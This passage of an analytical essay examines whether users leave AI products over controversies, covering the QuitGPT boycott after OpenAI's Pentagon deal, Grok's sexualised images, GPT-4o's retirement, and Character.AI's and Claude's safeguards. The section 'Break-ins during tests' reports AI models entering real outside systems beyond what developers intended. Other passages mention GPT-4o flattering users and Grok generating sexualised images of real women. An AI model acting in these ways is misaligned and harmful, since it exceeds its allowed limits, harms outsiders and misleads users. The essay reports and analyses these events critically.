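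The deadline and the dislike of AI could also have worked together. For years, a Windows 10 user who found Copilot irritating could do nothing and keep a working computer. Once support ended, doing nothing meant running an unsupported system, so even users who normally ignore such choices had to think about switching. Dislike of AI might then have led some users to choose Linux who would have stayed on Windows 10 had Microsoft kept supporting it. Neither cause would have moved these users alone, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real one.

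Traffic counts can't show whether people left Windows over AI or because Windows 10 lost support, but a survey of recent switchers could. It would need a random sample of people who had changed operating systems, since a poll on a Linux forum would reach mostly enthusiasts. Besides asking for their main reason, it could ask whether they would have switched if Windows 10 had kept its support, and whether they would have switched if Windows 11 had no AI. People who answer yes to the first question and no to the second left over AI. The survey would also need to ask what they objected to.

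### Searching without AI

People who want search without AI can switch more easily. DuckDuckGo, a search engine and browser marketed on privacy, lets users turn off its AI features and offers a separate search page without them. Singh reports that Google Search recommended DuckDuckGo to a user who asked for an AI-free experience.

Moves between search engines are hard to measure because Statcounter counts referrals rather than searches. A referral occurs when someone clicks on a search result and arrives at a site with Statcounter's code. A person who reads an AI summary and clicks on nothing isn't counted, so Google's measured share can fall even if nobody leaves Google.

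Suppose people make 1,000 searches on Google and 10 on a rival, and 60% of searches on each lead to a referral. The rival has 6 of 606 referrals, or 1.0%. Google then adds AI summaries, and only 40% of its searches now lead to a referral. The rival now has 6 of 406, or 1.5%. Its share has grown by about half, even though it has gained no users and the Google users who stopped clicking through may be happy with the summaries.

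Chatbots create a similar problem, because someone who replaces Google with a chatbot disappears from the search figures, just as someone who gives up searching would. Statcounter found that Bing's chat feature accounted for less than 0.01% of the traffic to its network, and pointed out that a service intended to answer questions gives people less reason to click. According to Windows Latest, a reporting error once led Statcounter to show Google losing about ten percentage points, which many people attributed to ChatGPT, when Google in fact had one of its best quarters.

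DuckDuckGo's own counts of searches would avoid the problem with referrals, but a small company can grow by a large percentage while taking few users from a large one. Suppose DuckDuckGo has 1% of searches and Google has 89%, roughly its share of American desktop searches in the model by Allcott and colleagues. If DuckDuckGo grew by 30% after an unpopular change at Google, and all the added searches came from Google, Google would lose about a third of one percent of its use. It would find that hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations.

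Counts of app installs would exaggerate the loss further, because people who try a search engine often go back. Most of the people Allcott and colleagues paid to use Bing did so. People who install DuckDuckGo because they are annoyed with Google have a stronger motive, so more of them may stay. The number still using DuckDuckGo several months later would be a useful figure.

Even if many users switched to AI-free search and stayed there, they would mainly push Google to offer search with less AI, because people who choose AI-free pages avoid correct summaries as well as wrong ones.

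### Firefox and Chrome

Statcounter found that the AI browsers Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Dia all identify themselves as Chrome. A person who leaves Chrome for one of them because they want *more* AI therefore still counts as a Chrome user. Chrome's measured share could hold steady while people switched to these browsers, and a fall in that share would understate how many people had left.

Firefox is an obvious alternative for people who want less AI, though an awkward one since Mozilla announced in December 2025 that Firefox would become an AI browser. It had 6.51% of desktop page views in July 2026, according to AbcLinuxu's *Statcounter*. Linux's share nearly doubled between May and July, so the page views Statcounter counted that month probably included many from disguised bots. These would make Firefox's share look too small if they identified themselves as Chrome, and too large if they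 identified themselves as Firefox.

This makes Statcounter a poor check on whether the announcement drove users away. If Firefox lost 9% of its users, which could have hidden much of the demand for its AI switch, a share of that size would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Statcounter's revisions to a single month's Linux figure were twice as large. In autumn 2025 it showed the long-obsolete Windows 7 rising from 0.88% to 9.61%, as Harper recounts, before it retracted the figure. Mozilla's own count of active installations would be a better check.

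## Switching between chatbots after public controversies

People leave a browser or an operating system at different times and for different reasons, so it is hard to connect their leaving to anything the vendor did. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 is easier to study because it grew over one weekend in response to one announcement by OpenAI of a deal, which the company amended three days later.

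### A boycott that began with political donations

The QuitGPT campaign started in January 2026, before the Pentagon was involved. Everything-PR traces it to donations of $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. OpenAI responded that employees' political donations are personal. On their website, quoted by Futurism, the organisers also blamed ChatGPT for mental-health crises brought on by flattery and dependence, and accused OpenAI's leaders of "lies, deception and recklessness". A freelance developer who cancelled a $20-a-month subscription told a reporter that Brockman's donation had been the last straw.

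Meanwhile Anthropic was arguing with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive refused, ruling out two uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026): mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to military work in general. The department was already using Claude on classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

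The next day, a Friday, Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and his administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that users spread "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and that some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store.

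QuitGPT now had a much bigger cause. According to Euronews (2026), it recommended switching to Gemini, Claude or one of three smaller services that it described as more private or open-source (Confer, Alpine and Lumo). It strongly advised against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People who wanted a chatbot with no military customers would have had to avoid Gemini, which had been on the Pentagon's own AI platform since December 2025, and Claude, which was in the Pentagon's classified systems.

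### The wording OpenAI added

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses of the contract. The first version let the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this limit to existing laws and directives. The limit on autonomous weapons likewise applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that it had protections besides the contract, because the models would run only on cloud servers, behind safety filters that OpenAI controlled, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

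On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced additional contract language under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, a practice Amodei had singled out four days earlier. The American government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a contract that permits every lawful use would permit an AI system to combine those records. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. It announced no change to the clause on weapons.

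Of the changes described so far, this comes closest to safer deployment. The department keeps the AI system, and the expected harm falls for people who may never have used ChatGPT, though how far is uncertain. Words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance of other people that also sweeps up Americans, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI and the department can check what happens on a classified network. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the language. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messaging that week only raised more questions about how willing it was to do the government's bidding.

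Axios attributes the amendment to the widespread backlash over surveillance. On the day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it, he conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. He was also about to face employees at a company-wide meeting.

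The backlash consisted of both exit and voice, and voice probably had more influence on OpenAI, which acted before anyone could know how many users would stay away. Unlike Lowenstein's silent diner, whose restaurant has to guess what was wrong with the meal, the people who left made their reason clear. They uninstalled the app on the day of the news, and thousands of them, or of people who agreed with them, wrote one-star reviews.

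### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The most widely repeated figure about the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that sells estimates of app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these changes for the United States:

| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls per day, 28 February to 3 March | +200% | The previous 30 days |
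| ChatGPT daily users, 28 February | −13% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | −2% | The previous week |
| Claude daily users, 28 February | +5% | The day before |

A rise of 295% means that 3.95 times as many people uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, but they may still have been a small share of users. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. If 0.05% of users remove the app on an ordinary day, for example, about 0.2% would have removed it that Saturday.

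Uninstalls stayed high for some time, peaking in the week of 9 to 15 March at roughly 200% above the app's average, according to *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026). With the same invented base, uninstalls at three times the usual rate from 28 February to 15 March would have removed an extra 1.6% of users, less anyone who reinstalled the app. Some of these people may also have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

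The 2% drop is a better guide than the 13% drop in daily users, which compares a Saturday with a Friday. People who use ChatGPT for work or school need it less at the weekend. Even 2% may be too high, since Lee gives the comparison date as 23 February, a Monday.

Claude's growth looks enormous partly because Claude, like DuckDuckGo, was far smaller than its main rival. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If the same ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 users that day for each one Claude gained.

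App Store rankings reflect recent downloads, not the number of people who use an app. Claude had also made most of its climb before the weekend. It ranked 124th on 28 January and in the twenties by 22 February, four days before Amodei's refusal, though Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was already in the news. Similarweb, another firm that estimates traffic, put Claude's American downloads that week at about 20 times their January level, but warned that the defence debate might not be the only reason, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. Advertising may also have contributed. Huang reports that Anthropic spent nearly thirteen times as much on it in the United States in the first quarter as it had a year earlier.

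### What the organisers counted

QuitGPT's own totals are much larger than the app data can confirm. It claimed 700,000 pledges by mid-February and later more than 2.5 million. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports that 2.5 million people had taken some action and that 1.5 million of them had cancelled paid subscriptions. But Tech Newsday describes 1.5 million as the number who had cancelled, shared a boycott message *or* registered on the website. By the summer the campaign was claiming four million "actions", which, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, include signatures and shares as well as cancellations. One person can therefore account for several actions, and some people who signed may still be paying.

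If 1.5 million subscribers really had cancelled, OpenAI would have noticed. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts its paying subscribers at roughly 50 million, so it would have lost about 3% of them. Alberto considers a milder scenario, in which 10 million users leave and 5% of them were paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is about 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Alberto calls this a rounding error. Both percentages are far below the 9.1% threshold for the hypothetical vendor in the section on economic theory.

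### Who was still paying in June

Users who leave in anger may return within two weeks, so it matters who stayed away. YipitData, a market research company, tracks subscriptions through the emailed receipts of a panel of Americans. Its *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* covers people who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. Of the 40,857 who paid only for ChatGPT, 80.4% were still paying for it on 30 June 2026, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who also paid for Claude.

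People who dropped one of the two services usually dropped ChatGPT. By June, 24.7% of the dual subscribers had only Claude, 5.0% had only ChatGPT, and about two-thirds were still paying for both.

The gap of 7.9 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of the boycott, because the two groups differed before it began. People who paid for two chatbots in December were already comparing them and could save $20 a month by dropping one. Many would have done so by June whatever OpenAI signed, and they may have preferred Claude because it was better at their work. YipitData warns that the result is an association and doesn't show that Claude caused anyone to leave.

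The comparison could also miss a real boycott. If the Pentagon deal drove away 3% of each group, both retention rates would fall by 3 points and the gap between them would stay the same. Most of the panel's leavers had paid only for ChatGPT, about 8,000 of them compared with some 670 dual subscribers. YipitData may also have missed some cancellations, because it counts a subscription bought directly from the vendor as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation.

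Cancellation dates would be more informative. If the boycott mattered, cancellations should jump in the first days of March in both groups, and those who cancelled then should be slower to come back than people who cancelled in, say, January.

The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes an analysis of card payments by the data firm Indagari, covering about 28 million American consumers. The number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, and kept rising after a spike in March. Many of the new subscribers therefore did not join during the weekend of the controversy, and may not have joined because of it. ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new subscribers.

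Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the polling firm Ipsos to survey a random sample of American adults, which avoids the peculiarities of receipt and card data. In the first days of March, 3.0% had used Claude in the past week. This rose to 4.4% in mid-March and was 4.3% in early April, an increase of around 3.5 million people since the start of March. The rise is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it isn't significant after adjusting for the fact that Epoch AI tracked ten services. The survey began after the boycott had taken off, so it has no figure from before the boycott, and it didn't ask people why they used Claude.

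### A decline that was already under way

ChatGPT had been losing market share for more than a year. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates from Apptopia, a competitor of Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about 2 percentage points a month. Most of the lost share went to Gemini and Grok.

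If the boycott had a large lasting effect, this decline should have become steeper, but it didn't. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the firm's brief for March, reports that ChatGPT fell from 57% of American daily users in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or 2.5 points a month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for May puts it at 38.1% in April, a drop of about 2 points a month since February. Apptopia sometimes changes which apps it includes, so small differences mean little, but these figures don't suggest a collapse in March.

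Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, a gain of 11.6 points. ChatGPT lost 7.2 points over the same months, so at least 4.4 points of Claude's gain must have come from apps whose makers had signed no deal that February.

ChatGPT's share of the market has fallen, but the market has grown enough that ChatGPT still gained users. It passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), two months after its share of the audience across apps and the web dropped below half for the first time. Nolan (2026) puts that share at 46.4% at the end of May, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

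Many people who tried Claude had not left ChatGPT. Apptopia's July brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairings Apptopia examined, such as Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in their old app after downloading the new one. But the ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude still spent almost as long each day in ChatGPT (24.9 minutes) as in Claude (26.1). The averages cover only people who opened the app on a given day, so anyone who gave up ChatGPT completely would not lower them.

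### Grok grew during its scandal

OpenAI's agreement angered users because of harm it might lead to, whereas Grok had already done harm on a large scale a few weeks earlier. From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

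Grok's user numbers went up. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for February puts Grok at 15.2% of daily users in January, its highest share yet, up from 12% in December. That increase is more than three times its average monthly gain during 2025. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), also using Apptopia data, reports a rise from 14% to 17.8%. Grok entered the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's store for the first time in January, with 7 million downloads as estimated in Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*. Kantrowitz (2026) points out that downloads surged just as the news broke.

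Some people may have installed Grok because of what they had read it would do. Others may have just heard its name more often, and Grok might have grown even faster without the scandal. The harm to the women in the pictures was an externality, and users can't discipline a vendor by leaving when the dangerous function is what they want.

Grok's number of daily users in the United States did fall later, by 28.2% between April and June. Apptopia found that a growing proportion of those who remained used it very often, which suggests that casual users were leaving. After three or four months, fading novelty or a better rival is as likely a cause as a delayed reaction to the images, and nobody seems to have asked the users why they left.

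### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. These incidents were much closer to what AI safety researchers worry about than a contract or a donation, because the models did something their developers had not intended and the victims were outsiders.

YipitData's panel and Apptopia's July brief both end in June, so the usage figures above don't cover how customers reacted. There are reasons to expect a weaker reaction than in March. A subscriber's chatbot worked the same after the disclosures as before. Several large companies also made similar admissions, so someone who wanted to leave over the incidents had fewer alternatives than in March, when one famous company had accepted a deal that another had refused.

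A strong reaction could also have done harm. Users would have learned of the incidents from the companies' own disclosures. If they had then left those companies for one that had not disclosed its incidents, or had never looked for any, the next company to find an incident would have had a reason to hide it. Daily user counts for each chatbot from July to October would help show whether users switched in this way, especially if the counts covered both companies that disclosed incidents and companies that did not.

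### Safety, ethics or politics

The people who left ChatGPT in March had heard at least three kinds of argument. One was about safety in a fairly narrow sense. Amodei wrote that today's best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that they would endanger soldiers and civilians. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees that the systems are unreliable and wants government agencies to ban generative AI from controlling any weapon. But she also thinks Anthropic promoted "ridiculous hype" about what the technology could do, and deserved half the blame for the military's wish to use it this way.

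The argument about surveillance is more about ethics or rights. By this argument, a system that tracks citizens with perfect reliability is worse than one that makes mistakes.

Politics also played a role. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and people on social media cited Brockman's donation as part of their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. People who disliked Trump could easily show it by switching to the company he had just attacked.

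Uninstall counts can't separate these motives, but their timing suggests that surveillance may not have been the main one. OpenAI announced its stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March, and weekly uninstalls peaked a week later. QuitGPT was still urging people to leave in the summer, by then arguing that OpenAI had too much power and political influence. If surveillance had been the main grievance, the new wording should have brought some people back, or at least slowed the departures. Perhaps users never heard about it or did not believe it. Either way, OpenAI received little visible reward for the one change that could have made anyone safer, and it has less reason to make another if it expects no reward.

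Ordinary users had no good way to compare the two companies' safeguards. OpenAI maintained that its contract protected against the same abuses better than Anthropic's earlier one, but users could not have checked this without understanding surveillance law and seeing both contracts in full. They could see that Anthropic had turned down a government customer and suffered for it. That was a sensible thing to go by, because a careless company can also promise to be careful, but it is unlikely to give up a large contract for the sake of a principle. The refusal worked a little like the guarantees in Akerlof's used-car market. But it was evidence about the company's character, and the chatbot that people downloaded that weekend was no safer than it had been the week before.

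### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Fortune puts the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million. Anthropic would need about 830,000 more people paying $20 a month for a year to bring in that much from consumers. It doesn't publish its number of subscribers. But if the 75% growth in Indagari's data were typical, and all of it were due to the dispute, Anthropic would have covered the loss if it had at least 1.1 million subscribers in January. Claude was already growing, so it would actually have needed more than that. Serving subscribers also costs money, as serving the Pentagon did.

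The $200 million contract equalled 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, which Alberto gives as $20 billion. The designation as a supply-chain risk threatened far more of the company's business, because it could force military contractors to stop using Claude as well. Anthropic spent much of the year fighting the designation in court, and in September the department said it had stopped using all of the company's products. One venture capital firm with ties to the president's family dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Other investors were less worried, and by June they valued Anthropic at close to $965 billion.

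The new subscribers don't explain Anthropic's refusal, because it could not have counted on them when it refused. They may make the next refusal easier, for Anthropic or for another company with a large consumer business. A firm that sells mainly to governments could not offset its losses this way. The Pentagon had a replacement within hours, so Americans' protection from AI surveillance depends more on the contract signed by the company users left than on the company they moved to.

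## Users who leave because of safeguards

The people who boycotted ChatGPT in March 2026 wanted OpenAI to accept stricter limits, but other users have quit a chatbot, or threatened to, because its vendor tightened its safeguards. Safeguards are restrictions and checks meant to reduce harm, such as a filter on sexual content, a reply that steers a distressed person towards help, or a check of the user's age. If enough of these users leave, the vendor loses money by making its product safer.

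### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a devoted following, from ChatGPT. Users protested at once. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the reversal a few days after the launch. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

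Neither OpenAI nor Quiroz-Gutierrez says how many subscribers cancelled, so the protest looks more like users complaining than users leaving. Some subscribers surely did cancel, but OpenAI gave in too quickly to have learned much from the cancellations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

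Safety was part of the dispute over GPT-4o's retirement, although OpenAI did not describe the retirement as a safety measure. Critics had faulted a version of GPT-4o for flattering its users. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the complaints about its successors partly to guardrails that OpenAI added to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote on X that most models say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Others called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", and a few tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o.

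OpenAI also promised to work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", and said it was still developing a version of ChatGPT for adults. Whether fewer refusals make a chatbot more dangerous depends on which refusals are removed. A chatbot can help with a murder mystery without making anyone less safe, but telling users that they can stop taking their medicine may put some of them at risk.

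The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following, because only paying users could still choose the model. If about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, as the figures in the section on chatbots suggest, 0.1% of all users is about 2% of those who had the choice. That share would be lower if subscribers make up more than 5% of daily users. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o, because the newer model was the default, and the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that many people stay with whatever they have.

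Estimates of the number of users differ by a factor of eight. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumes 100 million daily users and estimates 100,000, while *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* gives 800,000. If they all paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose between $24 million and $192 million a year, or at most 0.64% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

### Whether the newer models had become colder

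The psychologist Michael Keeman and a co-author tested the complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026). They compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 scripted conversations. Eight were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and the other six were about companionship, such as a user trying to start a romance with the chatbot. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each conversation. Each model went through every script five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total.

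Another AI model then scored every reply from 1 to 10. Empathy meant recognising and validating the user's feelings. Crisis detection meant noticing signs of danger and responding suitably. Advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
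| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of six scores | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4o has the lowest average, though Keeman and Keeman had expected it to have the highest. The differences in crisis detection and advice safety are statistically significant. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o at detecting crises but worse at giving safe advice. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes their distress. GPT-4o missed the danger in two of its five attempts, which lowered its average for crisis detection to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. But when a user asked for help with panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

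The newer model, GPT-5-mini, was better at noticing danger but worse at holding back advice. Its higher total score could be due to chance, and it also depends on a judgement about which fault is worse. Crisis detection counts for 30% of the total and advice safety for 20%. If those two weights were swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would score almost the same.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misidentified what they had lost. The scores count against the idea that GPT-4o was better at acknowledging people's feelings, but they are weaker evidence about warmth. The instructions to all three models included the words "Be warm", which may have removed the difference users noticed. No human rated the replies, and the scoring system belongs to Michael Keeman's company and has not been independently validated. The test also used the versions of the models that OpenAI supplies to developers,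 including GPT-4o from August 2024. Its newest model was GPT-5-mini, whereas the protesters in early 2026 were mostly complaining about GPT-5.2 in the ChatGPT app.

Keeman and Keeman suggest two reasons why users might have felt a loss that the scores don't show. The first is that GPT-4o was less consistent, and people remember its best moments. The evidence for this is thin, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and it inspired no campaign, though they reply that few people ever used o4-mini for conversation. The second is that GPT-4o's steady referrals to doctors came across as care. The newer models' alertness may also have felt cold. Someone who mentions a bad night and wants to talk about it may not welcome a crisis line number.

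Users had almost no way to see that crisis detection had improved. People in crisis are poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot has recognised the crisis, and everyone else sees only the false alarms.

### Character.AI's restrictions and its finances

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, for entertainment, company or romance. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reports that the company was under pressure at the time from a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how seven companies' chatbots affected children, and from lawsuits by several families, at least one over a teenager's suicide.

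The teenagers who lost access didn't leave by choice, so their departure doesn't count as exit. There may have been many of them. State attorneys general cite 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), though some accounts may have been dormant. Further changes provoked a revolt among the adults who stayed.

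404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts on Reddit and several forums devoted to resisting the company or finding alternatives. Users had new safeguards to complain about, namely content filters and age checks. They also had more adverts, tighter usage limits on free accounts and heavy promotion of a video feature, none of which protects anyone. The company had also replaced several popular models with PipSqueak 2, which one user described as generic and "lobotomized".

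The new model attracted some of the harshest criticism. A feedback thread about it drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative, and the top comment called it "way over dramatic". But the thread was for feedback on the model, so its comments don't measure how many people minded the filters more. The tighter usage limits applied to free users, so comparing how many free users and subscribers left would be a first step in separating the causes.

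Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive's sworn declaration contains some of the figures that vendors normally keep to themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, sets them out:

| Monthly revenue | Earlier | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million |
| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million |

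Both kinds of revenue were higher after the restrictions than before them, which suggests that paying users didn't leave in large numbers. But the safeguards may still have reduced revenue. The company credits marketing for some of the growth in subscriptions, and July 2025 was its first full month of advertising. Revenue might have grown faster without the filters, or dipped in late 2025 and recovered. The declaration also reports 12 million monthly users who spend an average of two hours a day on the app, but Rijo points out that it doesn't specify whether these figures date from before or after the company shut out teenagers.

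For the safeguards to have bankrupted Character.ai, they would have to have driven away about 60% of the revenue it could otherwise have earned. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on monthly revenue of $5.3 million, so it would have needed at least $13.3 million a month to break even at the same costs. The true share would have to be higher, because more users would have meant more spending on computers. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed but that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without them.

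A buyer could still decide that looser rules would bring users back. In December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI's chief executive described the new owner as committed to the platform's safety standards. State regulators were objecting to the sale ahead of a court hearing that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

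One popular Reddit post read "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". If the user meant it, the changes that spoiled the app may have done them some good, whatever the company's reasons.

### Age limits and identity checks on Claude

In September 2026, users threatened to cancel Claude in a Hacker News thread titled "Claude is no longer available for minors". Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, dated 18 May 2026, already restricted the consumer product to adults. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts.

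Enforcement may have become more noticeable by September. Some American states now require app stores to verify users' ages and share the results with app developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Claude's mobile app uses this information to block people under 18, state by state.

Anthropic runs two kinds of check, which users easily confuse. One is an age check for people whose behaviour suggests they are minors. They can show an identity document or take a selfie, from which an outside company, Yoti, estimates their age. Anthropic says Yoti deletes the images after checking them, and that Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail.

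The identity check requires more from users, who must give another company, Persona, a passport or driving licence and a selfie. According to TechRadar, Anthropic introduced the check in April 2026 for "certain capabilities" and said one reason was to prevent abuse. A spokesperson said that under the privacy policy that took effect in July, the company would require documents only from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). Anthropic promises that this data stays between the user, Persona and itself.

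One user quoted by The AI Downside objected that Anthropic could not work out a full name and address from past chats but would have both after an ID check. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this worry is reasonable for the identity check but mistaken for the age check. Another user, almost a textbook marginal user, barely used the subscription any more and would "simply cancel and use an open model" if Anthropic demanded ID. In bathory's thread *Identity verification on Claude*, also on Hacker News, the user data-ottawa wrote that the use of Persona might be enough to make them stop using Claude. But data-ottawa was already annoyed that people outside the United States couldn't get Anthropic's newest models.

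These are a few forum posts, mostly threats to cancel over something that might never happen to the poster. They show what some privacy-minded programmers dislike, but not whether anyone cancelled.

### Unfelt protection or clumsy safeguards

A pessimist would conclude that companies lose users when they add safeguards whose benefit those users don't feel. Having to upload a passport burdens an adult, but the benefit goes to a child they don't know. Crisis detection protects users themselves, but most don't need it on a given day. The comparison by Keeman and Keeman fits this account, since GPT-4o missed more danger signs, yet people fought to keep it. Grok fits too, since it gained users while it was producing sexualised images of real women.

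An optimist would answer that people object to clumsy or unexplained safeguards and would accept better ones. OpenAI conceded that some of its safeguards annoyed people to no purpose when it promised to reduce "preachy" replies. *Let Them Down Easy!* likewise found that people's opinions of a refusal depended heavily on how compliant it seemed. And if Keeman and Keeman are right that GPT-4o's referrals to a doctor felt caring, its admirers were partly mourning a safeguard. The dispute over Claude was also largely about how much Anthropic would learn about its users. Checking a selfie that an outside firm then deletes can keep children out, as checking a passport can, while revealing much less about the user.

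But better design can't keep every user. By January 2026, OpenAI had given its newer models a friendlier tone and let users adjust it, yet the remaining admirers of GPT-4o still begged Altman to keep it. Some of them wanted a relationship that the guardrails were meant to discourage, which no rewording could provide. Better design also can't keep people who refuse every method of proving their age.

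An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose a vendor kept its crisis detection unchanged but randomly gave half its users gentler wording, with a sentence explaining why the chatbot had raised the subject. If many more of that half stayed, the wording was driving users away. If both halves left at the same rate, and a separate group without the safeguard stayed, users were rejecting the protection itself. OpenAI's changes can't show which account is right, because the company altered its models' tone, abilities and safeguards together.

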